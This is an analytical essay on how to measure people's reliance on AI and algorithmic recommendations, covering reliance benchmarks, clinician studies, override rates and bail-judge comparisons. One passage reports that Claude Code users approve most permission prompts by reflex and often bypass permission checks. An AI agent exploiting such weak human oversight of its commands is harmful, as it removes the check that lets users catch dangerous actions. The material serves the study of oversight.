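The assumption about information matters a great deal, because real files don't always show which answer is better. Suppose the files in the worked example contain one useful warning sign, present in 70 of the 220 disagreements. The person's first answer was right in 50 of those 70, but in only 10 of the other 150. Somebody who knew this would keep their first answer when the sign was present and switch to the AI's answer in the other 150 disagreements, getting 740 + 50 + 140 = 930 decisions right.

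Or suppose the files contain nothing useful beyond what the person already responded to. The AI was right in 120 of the 156 disagreements where the person switched to its answer, and in 40 of the 64 where the person did not. Since it was right more than half the time in both groups, the best policy is to follow it in every disagreement, which gives 90% accuracy overall.

| What the information reveals | Benchmark | Appropriate reliance level | Best score at 70.9% reliance | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
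|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The better answer every time | 96.0% | 72.7% | 95.6% | 0.4 points | 7.2 points |
| One warning sign | 93.0% | 68.2% | 92.7% | 0.3 points | 4.3 points |
| Only what the person already used | 90.0% | 100% | 88.4% | 1.6 points | 0 points |

The losses here are in percentage points because the benchmark equals the baseline in the bottom row, so dividing by their difference would mean dividing by zero.

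The person makes the same decisions in every row, but the diagnosis changes. With perfect information the person under-relies slightly, and with one warning sign they over-rely slightly. In both cases the main fault is poor discrimination. In the bottom row there is no discrimination loss, and the person's only mistake was not following the AI. An evaluator who reports that "almost all the loss comes from choosing the wrong cases" is therefore making a claim about the contents of the files as well as about the person.

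Guo and colleagues address this by calculating the benchmark in two ways. When every case is unique, as with written reviews, the data contain only one outcome per case, so picking the better answer each time gives an upper bound. The 96% is an upper bound of this kind, and it includes some of the hindsight they set out to remove. For a lower bound, they group similar cases, find the better choice for each group, and test those choices on cases they had set aside.

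Guo and colleagues applied the method to three published experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test with an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had failed to help because they made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI more than was ideal, but that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, under both versions of the benchmark. They suggest that explanations should help people see where the AI is likely to fail, instead of adjusting their overall trust in it.

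In an experiment by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better at this that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from the human answers. Such an experiment cannot show much about how well people combine their own judgement with the AI's. An evaluator can check how much there was to gain from combining the two before faulting how people relied on the AI.

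Campagner and colleagues criticize Guo and colleagues' appropriate reliance level for covering acceptance of the AI's right answers but not rejection of its wrong ones. This is a fair criticism of the level on its own, but the discrimination loss does include the effect of accepting wrong recommendations in place of right ones. Other limits are harder to address. The ideal decision-maker must choose one of two answers, whereas a person estimating a risk will often settle somewhere between them. We also can't tell from a large discrimination loss whether the person misjudged the AI or themselves.

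### The experiments behind the measures

Raees and Papangelis narrowed 729 search results to their 22 studies by keeping only peer-reviewed experiments that measured whether reliance was appropriate, rather than how often people agreed with the AI. Ten of the 22 use the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view. Thirteen report over-reliance and eight report under-reliance. That imbalance may contribute to any general impression that people trust AI too much, because a study that counts only accepted wrong recommendations cannot detect under-reliance.

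As noted earlier, 20 of the studies used novices. This affects how far the results generalise, and probably also how well participants discriminated, because discrimination depends on noticing that something about a case makes the AI's answer doubtful. Experience in a field should help people notice this.

Seven of the 22 studies used a simulated AI whose recommendations were scripted, which let researchers set its accuracy and choose where it made errors. But a real model's errors tend to have causes, such as a blurred image or an unusual patient, that an attentive person may learn to spot. If researchers place errors at random, participants have no such pattern to learn and may look worse at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones than they would be with a real system.

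Among the studies in the review that tried to improve reliance, seven reported a positive effect, five a negative effect and six no effect. Those counts are hard to interpret when the studies define success differently. An intervention that makes people override the AI more often will improve the traditional over-reliance rate even if they become no better at choosing when to override.

Most of these measures also assume that the task has a fixed right answer and that the person either accepts or rejects a recommendation. Raees and Papangelis note that generative AI often fits neither assumption. For example, if a caseworker keeps half of an AI-drafted report and rewrites the rest, the result fits none of the eight rows.

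### Clinicians who kept their own answer

Campagner and colleagues tested a new set of measures on four studies in which doctors diagnosed real past cases, mostly with a simulated AI. All four used the two-step protocol. The influence index is the change in agreement with the AI between the first and final decisions, after correcting both for chance. Automation bias compares how often people gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one with how often they kept their own. Self-anchoring bias compares how often people kept a wrong answer when the AI's was right with how often they switched to the AI's. Both biases are odds ratios, and a value above 1 means the harmful response was more common.

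| | Knee MRI | Spinal X-ray | ECG | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 12 | 7 | 21 | 274 |
| Final agreement with the AI | 71% | 72% | 79% | 81% |
| Influence index | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Automation bias | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Self-anchoring bias | 6.94 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 1.90 |

The first two columns best show why measuring agreement alone is not enough. The radiologists reading knee scans and the orthopaedists reading spinal X-rays agreed with the AI almost equally often. But the AI had almost no net effect on how often the radiologists agreed with it, and a considerable effect on how often the orthopaedists did. The X-ray figures come from only seven doctors and 12 images, so their exact values deserve little weight.

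In the worked cases, automation bias is (36/964) / (24/976) = 1.52 and self-anchoring bias is (40/960) / (120/880) = 0.31. Campagner and colleagues prefer these ratios to relative self-reliance and relative AI reliance partly because the ratios use every case, which should make the estimates more precise. That gain seems illusory here, because dividing 36 by 24 gives 1.5, nearly the same result as the full automation bias formula, and the uncertainty still depends almost entirely on those two small counts.

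They also propose a single score for appropriate reliance. It counts cases where the person rightly switched to the AI's answer or rightly kept their own, and uses confidence ratings to include cases where the two agreed. Those cases count if both were right and the person became more confident after seeing the recommendation, or if both were wrong and the person became less confident. Including them is sensible, since advice can affect someone without changing their answer.

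Agreements are so numerous that they can dominate the score. The worked cases contain 144 good responses to disagreement and 780 agreements, so the score could be anywhere from 14.4% to 92.4%, depending on unspecified confidence ratings. A doctor gets no credit for cases where they were already right and fully confident, because their confidence cannot rise.

*Calibrating Reliance*, a paper by Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini at the AAAI-26 conference, applies the same score to the same studies, treating the endoscopy work as three separate studies. On its scale, 0.5 or more is "very good" and anything below 0.2 is "insufficient". The ECG study scores 0.17 in this paper, which is "insufficient", but 0.52 in Campagner and colleagues' paper, which would be "very good". The two papers might have handled confidence differently, since Campagner and colleagues describe no confidence ratings for that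 study, but neither paper explains the difference in scores. Until the difference is explained, the score is a poor basis for the regulatory use that Cabitza and colleagues propose.

Their findings about behaviour are more consistent. When the AI contradicted a doctor's first diagnosis, the doctor switched in about 28% of cases, far less often than the person in the worked cases. Cabitza and colleagues call giving up a correct answer "misuse" and rejecting the AI's correct answer "disuse". Doctors were much more likely to keep a correct answer than to abandon it, and in most of the studies they rejected correct advice more often than they took it. Cabitza and colleagues conclude that disuse is a bigger obstacle than misuse and that the usual worry about over-reliance is misplaced, at least for second opinions in diagnosis.

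Guo and colleagues' objection applies to that conclusion. In the MRI study, the radiologists' first answers were right 79% of the time and the AI was right 80% of the time. With such similar accuracy on a yes-or-no question, each was right in about half of their disagreements. A radiologist who could not tell when the AI was right therefore lost almost no accuracy by keeping their first answer. Yet this study has by far the highest self-anchoring score. The ECG study provides better evidence of under-reliance. The doctors' first answers were right 56% of the time and the AI was right 70% of the time, but the doctors switched in only about a third of disagreements. Even there, they had some reason to doubt the AI, because the researchers had made 40% of the accompanying explanations wrong or not fully relevant.

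### Whether the first decision changes the second

All the studies that Cabitza and colleagues pooled used the two-step protocol, which may itself have caused some of the stubbornness they recorded. Schoeffer and colleagues cite two reasons to study the one-step design instead. People may anchor on their first guess, and many workplaces never ask for one. In Fogliato and colleagues' study, the veterinary radiologists who answered first did follow the AI's positive findings somewhat less often.

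If committing to a first answer makes people cling to it, a two-step experiment will understate relative AI reliance and overstate relative self-reliance compared with a workplace where the recommendation appears from the start. Careless first answers, which Bentegeac and colleagues found hints of in their trial, would have the opposite effect. People easily give up a hasty wrong answer, so each one can add to relative AI reliance even if the AI hasn't changed anyone's considered opinion.

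In the third experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some people saw the AI's prediction at once, and others saw it only after giving a first answer. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy. In their main text, Guo and colleagues report that people who answered first came closer to the appropriate reliance level but were slightly worse at telling which recommendations to follow. In their appendix, where they repeat the analysis with the lower-bound benchmark, they appear to report the opposite about reliance, so the reanalysis doesn't settle whether answering first helps.

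Studies can't easily drop the first decision, because relative AI reliance, relative self-reliance and the reliance level all depend on it. One compromise is to separate the two decisions in time. Guo and colleagues illustrate their method with an imagined study in which people judge all 20 defendants alone before judging them again with the AI, although some would remember their earlier answers.

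Their framework also treats supplying the human answer and making the final decision as separate roles, which suggests another approach. An office could give a sample of files to colleagues who never see the AI's recommendation and use their answers as the human answers, while its reviewers work as usual. The office would learn how often its reviewers side with the AI when a typical colleague would disagree with it, but not how often reviewers abandoned their own views.

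## Override rates

An office can count overrides without asking anyone for a first decision. The override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of cases in which the person saw a recommendation and could have departed from it. In the worked cases, the person's final decision differs from the AI's recommendation 64 times in 1,000, so the rate is 6.4%.

Published override rates range from under 1% to over 90%, partly because people behave differently and partly because offices count overrides differently.

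### Deciding what to count

The office has to decide how to count a recommendation that someone partly follows. This choice can greatly change the override rate, as hospital drug alerts show. When a doctor prescribes a drug that interacts with another the patient takes, the prescribing software shows a warning, which may advise dropping the drug, changing the dose or monitoring the patient. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, counted 7,098 of these alerts for inpatients at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, in 2020. Physicians overrode 6,551 of them, or 92.2%. But the most common reasons they gave were "Will Monitor as Recommended" (33%) and "Will Adjust the Dose as Recommended" (27.1%). These physicians kept the prescription and said they would do what the alert advised. Counting those cases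 as acceptances leaves 2,614 overrides and lowers the rate to 36.8%. The real figure could lie anywhere between the two, since giving a reason does not prove that the physician monitored the patient or adjusted the dose.

The override rate also depends on whether it counts alerts or patients. Suppose an alert fires for 100 patients, and doctors accept it for 90 and override it for ten. For those ten, it fires again at each of four later renewals, and doctors override it each time. They have then overridden 50 of 140 alerts, or 36%, although they disagreed with the software about only 10% of the patients.

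Some systems allow overrides in one direction only. In Spain, when a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner, a police officer fills in a questionnaire and the VioGén software returns one of five risk levels, which determines how much protection she gets. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an external audit, reports that officers keep the software's level in 95% of cases. Officers can raise the level by hand, but neither the audit nor AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) mentions a way to lower it. If there is none, the 95% includes any cases in which officers thought the level was too high but had to keep it.

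That figure is also old. AlgorithmWatch traces it to a 2014 study, yet officials gave the New York Times about the same figure in 2024, in an article that The Star reprinted. In 2019, Spain added a second calculation for the risk of a lethal assault, which can raise the level automatically, so the software may now make some of the increases that officers once had to make themselves. The rate may have held steady through that change, or officials may have been repeating an old number. None of the three accounts gives the number of assessments behind the figure or makes clear whether a woman whom police assessed five times counts once or five times.

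People can also get the result they want without overriding anything. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a score to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. The software recommended a profile based on eight facts from its records and a caseworker's answers to 16 more questions. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, report that staff corrected fewer than 4% of profiles. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites early statistics that put the figure at just under 1%. But Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur also note that caseworkers sometimes chose answers with the resulting profile in mind. In a log of final decisions, those cases look like agreement. An office can look for this by storing every version of the form and counting how often someone edits an answer after seeing the score.

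Finally, override rates leave out cases that nobody reviewed. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask the user's permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts, an override rate of 3%. The figure covers only prompts that appeared, and many users have arranged to see fewer. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks.

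Such rules can change the override rate substantially. If a developer sees 1,000 prompts and rejects 30, their override rate is 3%. Suppose they then write a rule that lets through 800 routine commands they would have approved anyway. They now see 200 prompts and reject the same 30, so their override rate is 15%.

Counting only rejected prompts would miss other ways that experienced users intervene. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes data that Anthropic published in February 2026. New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Over the same range of experience, interruptions rose from about 5% of work steps to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users stop checking each step and intervene when something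 goes wrong.

To show the size of each effect, suppose the worked cases are risk ratings, 700 low and 300 high, and that 34 of the 64 overrides raise a low rating while 30 lower a high one. Suppose also that in another 90 cases the person accepts the rating but changes a detail, such as the date of the next visit.

| What the office counts | Calculation | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Changed ratings | 64 / 1,000 | 6.4% |
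| Changed ratings and changed details | 154 / 1,000 | 15.4% |
| Changed ratings, with 600 extra cases that nobody opened | 64 / 1,600 | 4.0% |
| Raised ratings only, out of all cases | 34 / 1,000 | 3.4% |
| Raised ratings only, out of ratings that someone could raise | 34 / 700 | 4.9% |
| Changed ratings, if the person makes 40 of the 64 changes by editing the inputs | 24 / 1,000 | 2.4% |

A published rate therefore needs its date and its denominator beside it.

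| System | How it works | Date of the data | Denominator | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VioGén, Spain | Weighted sum of answers | 2014 study; officials repeated the figure in 2024 | Risk levels, number not given | About 5% |
| Job-centre profiling, Poland | Points and fixed cut-offs | In use 2014–2019 | Profiles, number not given | Just under 1% early on; elsewhere "below 4%" |
| Drug-interaction alerts, Medina | Warnings about known interactions | 2020 | 7,098 inpatient alerts | 92.2% |
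| Claude Code, permission prompts | Language model | Published August 2026 | Prompts shown | 3% |
| Claude Code, proposed plans | Language model | Published August 2026 | Plans shown | 39% |

Of these systems, only Claude Code is AI as most people now use the word. One of VioGén's developers told AlgorithmWatch that the system uses a "simple algorithm", and Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur point out that a published article mistook the Polish score for AI. People may well respond differently to a checklist score than to a system that can give arguments for its recommendation, so the older figures are a weak guide to how often people will override newer systems.

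### One rate, many reviewers

If people never change an answer that the AI agrees with, every override begins as a disagreement in which the person holds firm. The override rate then depends on how often the two disagree at first and how often the person gives way:

Override rate = share of initial disagreements × (1 − reliance level) = 22% × 29.1% = 6.4%

Very different people can produce the same result.

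| Initial disagreements | Reliance level | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| 64% | 90% | 6.4% |
| 22% | 70.9% | 6.4% |
| 8% | 20% | 6.4% |

The person in the top row disagrees with the AI about most cases but nearly always backs down, while the person in the bottom row seldom disagrees and seldom backs down when they do. A manager might want to raise opposite concerns with them, but can't tell from the override rate which person is which.

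The override rate also doesn't measure whether the overrides were right. A more discerning reviewer could switch to the AI's answer as often as the reviewer in the worked cases but choose the best cases for switching, as the ideal decision-maker described earlier does. Both would override 64 recommendations and so have the same override rate.

| | Reviewer in the worked cases | Discerning reviewer |
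|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 24 | 60 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 40 | 4 |
| Override rate | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Right final decisions | 884 | 956 |
| Accuracy | 88.4% | 95.6% |

A reviewer whose 64 overrides all rejected correct recommendations would lose 64 of the AI's 900 correct decisions and finish at 83.6% accuracy. The same override rate is thus compatible with any accuracy from 83.6% to 95.6%, which can be much better or much worse than leaving the AI to decide alone.

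The override rate does limit how much a reviewer can improve on the AI, because each override can correct at most one error. A reviewer who overrides 1% of cases cannot beat the AI's accuracy by more than one percentage point. If an audit finds that the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, that reviewer must have let through at least nine in ten of the errors. Calculating this minimum is about the most useful thing anyone can do with a low override rate, but it requires an independent estimate of how often the AI is wrong.

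Without that estimate, a low override rate could mean that the recommendations are good or that nobody is checking them. The Polish case is a reason not to assume they are good. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur obtained internal documents showing that the ministry had tuned the formula to put about 20% of unemployed people in the first profile, 60% in the second and 20% in the third. It later changed the target to 15%, 70% and 15%, which it estimated would affect the classification of more than a tenth of the unemployed. Staff accepted more than 96% of the results, although the ministry had done no statistical analysis to match the profiles to people's needs or to estimate their chances of finding work.

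In Spain, the New York Times found risk levels for 98 women whose partners or former partners later killed them, and 55 of the women were rated negligible or low. Raising the level might have saved their lives. We can't tell from these cases how often officers should have raised it, because 83% of all active cases are rated negligible or low and very few end in a killing. The interior ministry also objects that some of the killings took place more than a year after the assessment.

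A high override rate is just as ambiguous. *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* reports that clinicians override up to 90% of interaction alerts, and attributes this to alerts of little clinical relevance, poor visual design and inconsistent drug databases. On that account, most overrides are sensible responses to poor alerts. But *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that useless alerts can also make overriding a habit, so that clinicians dismiss the occasional important one.

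Override rates can also depend heavily on the mix of cases. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts from 2020 to 2024 about patients whose genes affect how they break down certain common painkillers. Prescribers overrode 882 alerts (37%), with rates of 4% in emergency departments and 52% in family and internal medicine. When the patient had taken this kind of painkiller before, they overrode 845 of 1,412 alerts (60%), compared with 37 of 949 (4%) when the patient had not. Family doctors may see more patients who already take the drug without trouble, so the difference between departments does not by itself show that family doctors are careless or that emergency doctors accept alerts without thinking. An office that compares its reviewers should at least compare them on similar cases.

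A falling override rate tends to worry people, sometimes rightly. Suppose the rate in the worked cases halves to 3.2%. The AI may have improved, so that it now disagrees with the person in 11% of cases instead of 22%, while the person gives way in the same share of disagreements as before. Or the AI and the disagreements may be unchanged, but the person now gives way in 85.5% of disagreements instead of 70.9%. The first is probably good news, but the second may mean that the person is losing interest. To tell them apart, the office could ask reviewers to record a first decision in a small random sample of cases each month.

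### Why people follow a recommendation they doubt

The override rate depends on the effort and risk of overriding a recommendation, as well as on what people think of it. In Poland, caseworkers had to write a justification if they changed the recommended profile, but not if they accepted it. According to AlgorithmWatch, staff mostly lacked the time to consider the result in detail, but they also feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision to overrule it.

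McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, put such costs into a mathematical model. A judge can jail a defendant, which is safe, or release the defendant, which is risky. Jailing someone who would have behaved well has a cost, c₁, and releasing someone who goes on to offend has another, c₂. The judge does best to release whenever the probability of an offence is no higher than

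c₁ / (c₁ + c₂)

With costs of 1 and 4, that threshold is 20%.

The model then adds an extra penalty, d, for mistakes that go against the algorithm's advice. If the algorithm recommends jail and the judge releases someone who offends, the judge's total penalty is c₂ + d. The threshold for release falls to c₁ / (c₁ + c₂ + d), which is 10% if d is 5. A judge who puts the risk at 15% after weighing everything, including the algorithm's advice, would release the defendant without the extra penalty but jails them because of it.

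A recommendation to release can instead raise the judge's threshold for jailing a defendant. If jailing a harmless defendant against the algorithm's advice carries an extra penalty of 1, the threshold rises to (1 + 1) / (1 + 4 + 1), or 33%. A judge who puts the risk between 10% and 33% therefore follows the algorithm's recommendation, whether it is to jail or to release.

McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that the extra penalty for departing from a recommendation could be institutional, such as audits or a public backlash. It could also be psychological, because people may treat the recommendation as the default and feel a loss more keenly when they have departed from it. In both cases the judge fails to use information about the defendant that the algorithm lacks. In their model, the remedy is to withhold the recommendation when the algorithm's prediction is least certain, which loses some information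 but lets the judge decide without a penalty. An office that tried this would have to reinterpret its override rate. The rate would no longer include borderline cases, which probably account for many of the overrides, so it could fall even as people made more decisions for themselves.

The model shows what would follow if such costs exist. The best evidence here that recommendations do more than inform comes from *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024), which covers about 131,000 bail decisions in Kentucky between 2011 and 2013. Court staff scored defendants on a checklist of factors such as a pending case, and told judges over the phone whether the risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011 a new law added a recommendation to release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money, while the scoring stayed the same.

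With the recommendation, the share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants whom judges released without money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from a base of 31%. There was no similar increase for high-risk defendants, who had no recommendation. Judges had already been able to hear the risk level, so the recommendation should have made no difference if they only wanted information. Albright also compared defendants just below the cut-off for high risk with those just above it, before and after the law. The recommendation raised the share of lenient decisions for these borderline defendants by 7.6 percentage points, from a base of 16%.

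The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some may previously have ignored. Albright estimates that judges had consulted it in about 81% of cases before the law. Allowing for this reduces the borderline effect to 6.2 points, which is still large.

Paperwork is unlikely to explain the result, because a judge could override the recommendation by saying a few words, such as "flight risk", to the officer on the phone. Albright's explanation is that if a judge followed the recommendation and the released defendant committed a violent crime, the legislature would take some of the blame. That seems plausible, but the data do not include judges' reasons. Some judges may have felt they should respect the legislature's wishes, or taken the recommendation as a sign of what other judges would do.

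Judges still required money in more than half of the cases where the law recommended against it, so a recommendation can have a large effect even when people usually override it.

Police in Spain may get similar protection from blame. Susana Pavlou, who co-authored a European Union report on VioGén and other police efforts against violence towards women, told the New York Times that the algorithm "kind of absolves the police of any responsibility" for assessing a victim's situation. But fear of blame does not always make people defer to an algorithm. The freelancers in Almog's experiment followed the AI less when an evaluator could see how often they did so.

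Override rates also depend on local habits. According to AlgorithmWatch, the computer's answer was in effect final in some Polish job centres, while others treated it as one part of a broader assessment. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same system, argues that researchers have concentrated on the limits of human attention and neglected contextual influences, which it groups into policy, organisation, professional norms and technology. A national override rate averages over these differences, so an office that publishes rates by branch will learn more.

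### Alarms and quotas

A very low override rate is a reasonable warning sign because it limits how many errors reviewers can have caught. Suppose an audit finds that the AI is wrong in about 10% of cases, and the office would worry if reviewers caught fewer than a fifth of those errors. Catching a fifth requires overriding at least 2% of all cases, so a lower rate is a reason to look more closely. A rate above 2% doesn't prove that reviewers are catching enough errors, because they may be overriding correct decisions.

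Override rates based on few cases will produce false alarms. A reviewer whose long-run override rate is 6.4% has about a one-in-four chance of overriding nothing in a batch of 20 cases, and about a 4% chance in a batch of 50. The office should wait for a few hundred cases before drawing conclusions about one person.

The alarm should also lead to an investigation, not a reprimand. Anthropic responded this way to its 97% approval rate for permission prompts. The high rate could have been correct, since most prompts probably concern safe commands. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed, which suggested that they could push back and were approving commands by reflex. (This comparison is loose, since rejecting a plan may only mean asking for a better one.) Anthropic then ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary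 prompts. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most of the prompts with an automatic check. The testers were also not working on their own projects, where they might have taken more care. Even so, the experiment resolved a question that could not be settled from the approval rate alone.

Turning the alarm into a quota would be a mistake. Suppose a manager learns that the AI is wrong in 10% of cases and requires reviewers to override 10% of recommendations. The reviewer in the worked cases has made 64 overrides and needs 36 more. They followed 936 recommendations, of which 860 were right and 76 wrong. If they could tell which were wrong, they would already have overridden them. If they pick 36 at random, they can expect to correct about three errors and introduce about 33. Meeting the quota would therefore lower accuracy from 88.4% to about 85.4%.

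The extra overrides would help only if more than half of them were right, but just 8% of the recommendations that the reviewer followed were wrong. A maximum would also cause problems, because reviewers who reached it would have to accept recommendations they knew to be wrong or, as some Polish caseworkers did, change the answers on the form.

Many reviewers would find a less harmful way to meet a minimum override rate. If the office counts partial changes as overrides, they can move a follow-up visit by a day in 36 cases and reach 10% without changing any important decision.

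## Whether the overrides were right

To find out whether a reviewer's overrides improve decisions, an office has to know how many overrides were right, and often it can't. Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 100 defendants before trial. The judge releases 80 and detains the other 20. Of the 80, eight later miss a court date or are arrested again, which researchers call pretrial misconduct.

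Each of the 20 detentions prevented misconduct only if the defendant would have committed it. Since all 20 were in jail, the records are compatible with every row of this table:

| Assumption about the 20 detained | Would have committed misconduct | Misconduct rate if the judge had released all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None would have | 0 | 8% |
| Same rate as the 80 released | 2 | 10% |
| Half would have | 10 | 18% |
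| All would have | 20 | 28% |

This is the selective-labels problem mentioned earlier. The judge presumably detained some defendants because something about them looked worse, so we can't assume that they resemble the released ones. We want to know whether this judgment was right.

When a judge releases a defendant whom the algorithm recommended detaining, the court does learn what happens next. But it can't tell whether the judge released the right high-risk defendants, because those who stayed in jail have no outcomes to compare. A firm has the same difficulty judging its hiring choices, because it sees only the work of the people it hires.

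### Estimating the missing outcomes

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) avoided the problem in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. They studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's algorithm gave points for factors such as age and previous arrests, and recommended detention for the roughly 16% of defendants with the highest risk of a new arrest.

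Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% overall. But the algorithm recommended detention so seldom that more than half of all overrides (3,784 of 6,926) jailed someone whom the algorithm had recommended releasing. There is no way to observe what those defendants would have done if released. When Angelova and colleagues assumed either the best or the worst about every detained defendant, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

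Their solution begins with how the court assigns cases. The court runs day and night, and judges rotate through the shifts, so defendants arrested at the same time and place get a judge more or less by chance. Because the judges see similar mixes of defendants, differences in their results mostly reflect their decisions.

If a judge released every defendant, no outcomes would be missing, and the misconduct rate for all defendants could be measured directly. None of these judges does this, but their release rates range from just above 70% to over 95%. Angelova and colleagues plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the defendants that judge released, fitted a line through the points, and extended it to a release rate of 100%. This gave an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7% for all defendants.

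They then repeated the exercise for defendants below each of several cut-offs in the risk score. The results estimate what would happen if the algorithm decided alone and released everyone below the cut-off:

| Share of defendants the algorithm releases | Estimated misconduct among them |
|---|---|
| 69.4% | 11.5% |
| 79.9% | 13.0% |
| 84.5% (its actual recommendations) | 13.8% |
| 92.1% | 14.2% |
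| 100% | 14.7% |

Finally, they compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate:

Difference = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

Suppose a judge releases 80% of defendants and 16% of those commit misconduct. If the algorithm released the 80% with the lowest risk scores, about 13% would commit misconduct, so the judge's rate is 3 percentage points higher. Comparing the two at the same release rate separates skill from leniency. A judge who is stricter than the algorithm's designers but agrees with the algorithm about which defendants are riskier gets a difference of zero, despite overriding many recommendations. The difference is nonzero only if the judge releases different people than the algorithm would, and it is negative if the judge chooses better.

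### How the judges compared with the algorithm

On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than under the algorithm (95% confidence interval roughly 1.5 to 3.4). Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. These figures come from the 2023 working paper. The abstract of the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 gives the same 90% and 10%.

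In the raw estimates, 76% of judges did worse than the algorithm, but many of those estimates are noisy. Because the typical judge was worse than the algorithm, chance will have wrongly put more judges on the better side than on the worse side. Correcting for this gives the 90% figure, and a second method gives 92%. Other ways of dividing the judges into better and worse give between 87% and 98%, so the finding that most of these judges did worse than the algorithm looks solid.

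Angelova and colleagues also estimate, on weaker evidence, that 69% of judges saw more misconduct by defendants than they would have by releasing the same number at random. The confidence interval runs from about 42% to 97%, and the estimate drops to 41% without the adjustment for shifts.

The judges released 83% of defendants, of whom 15.9% committed misconduct, whereas the estimated rate if everybody had been released is 14.7%. If both figures were exact, only about 9% of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct, so the judges would have been detaining people who were less likely to do so than those they released. But the 14.7% is uncertain by plus or minus a couple of points, and because only about a sixth of defendants were detained, the figure for them could be anything from zero to about 20%. Releasing everybody would still have increased the total amount of misconduct,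 from about 13 incidents per 100 defendants to about 15, because more people would have been free to commit it.

### Similar override rates, different results

To find out what distinguished the better judges, Angelova and colleagues divided the 62 into 19 "high-skill" and 43 "low-skill" judges. "High-skill" is a generous label, since it covers any judge whose estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%. On average, the high-skill judges had misconduct rates 1.5 points below the algorithm's, and the low-skill judges had rates 3.5 points above it. Sorting judges by their results will exaggerate the gap, but it was not just luck. Judges whose early cases predicted a result one point worse than the algorithm's were, on average, about 0.7 points worse in later cases.

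The two groups overrode the algorithm at similar rates and at similar points on the risk scale. Their release rates also fell by similar amounts where the recommendation switched from release to detention. A court that ranked its judges by override rate would therefore have learned almost nothing about whose overrides to trust. The two groups resemble the invented reviewers, who both overrode 6.4% of recommendations but with very different accuracy.

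The difference seems to lie in how judges used information the algorithm lacked. Angelova and colleagues built a model that predicted each group's decisions from the algorithm's own inputs. If the judges had made the predicted decisions, both groups would have done about equally well, and slightly worse than the algorithm. The better group's actual decisions were better than the predicted ones, while the other group's were worse.

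Several details fit this explanation. The weaker judges were 9 percentage points less likely to release defendants with an out-of-state address than similar defendants without one, although such an address is a poor guide to risk. For the better judges, the gap was 3 points. After the weaker judges heard the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by about 6 points over the next four shifts. The better judges showed no such drop, though the difference between the groups could be due to chance. In a survey that 28 judges completed, the better ones put more weight on mental health, drug problems and money when setting bail, and less on race.

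Judges who had been police officers did worse than other judges, but experience, sex and political party had no clear relationship with skill, so a court would struggle to tell from CVs which judges override well.

Override rates may be more informative in other settings. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, in which hiring managers who overrode recommendations more often ended up with worse hires. They also cite two medical studies with contrasting findings. Abaluck and colleagues found that most departures from guidelines for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, were not justified by how patients respond to treatment. But Finkelstein and colleagues found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less than other patients do, possibly because they know more.

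### A scoring fault in Allegheny County

The bail study estimates how well a judge's decisions turn out overall, but it can't show whether a judge notices when a particular recommendation is wrong. An accident in Allegheny County gave researchers a chance to study this.

The county's Family Screening Tool shows child-welfare hotline workers a score from 1 to 20, based on the risk that a child will enter foster care or be reported again. If the foster-care score is 18 or more, the tool labels the report a "mandatory screen-in", but a worker can still decline to investigate if a supervisor agrees.

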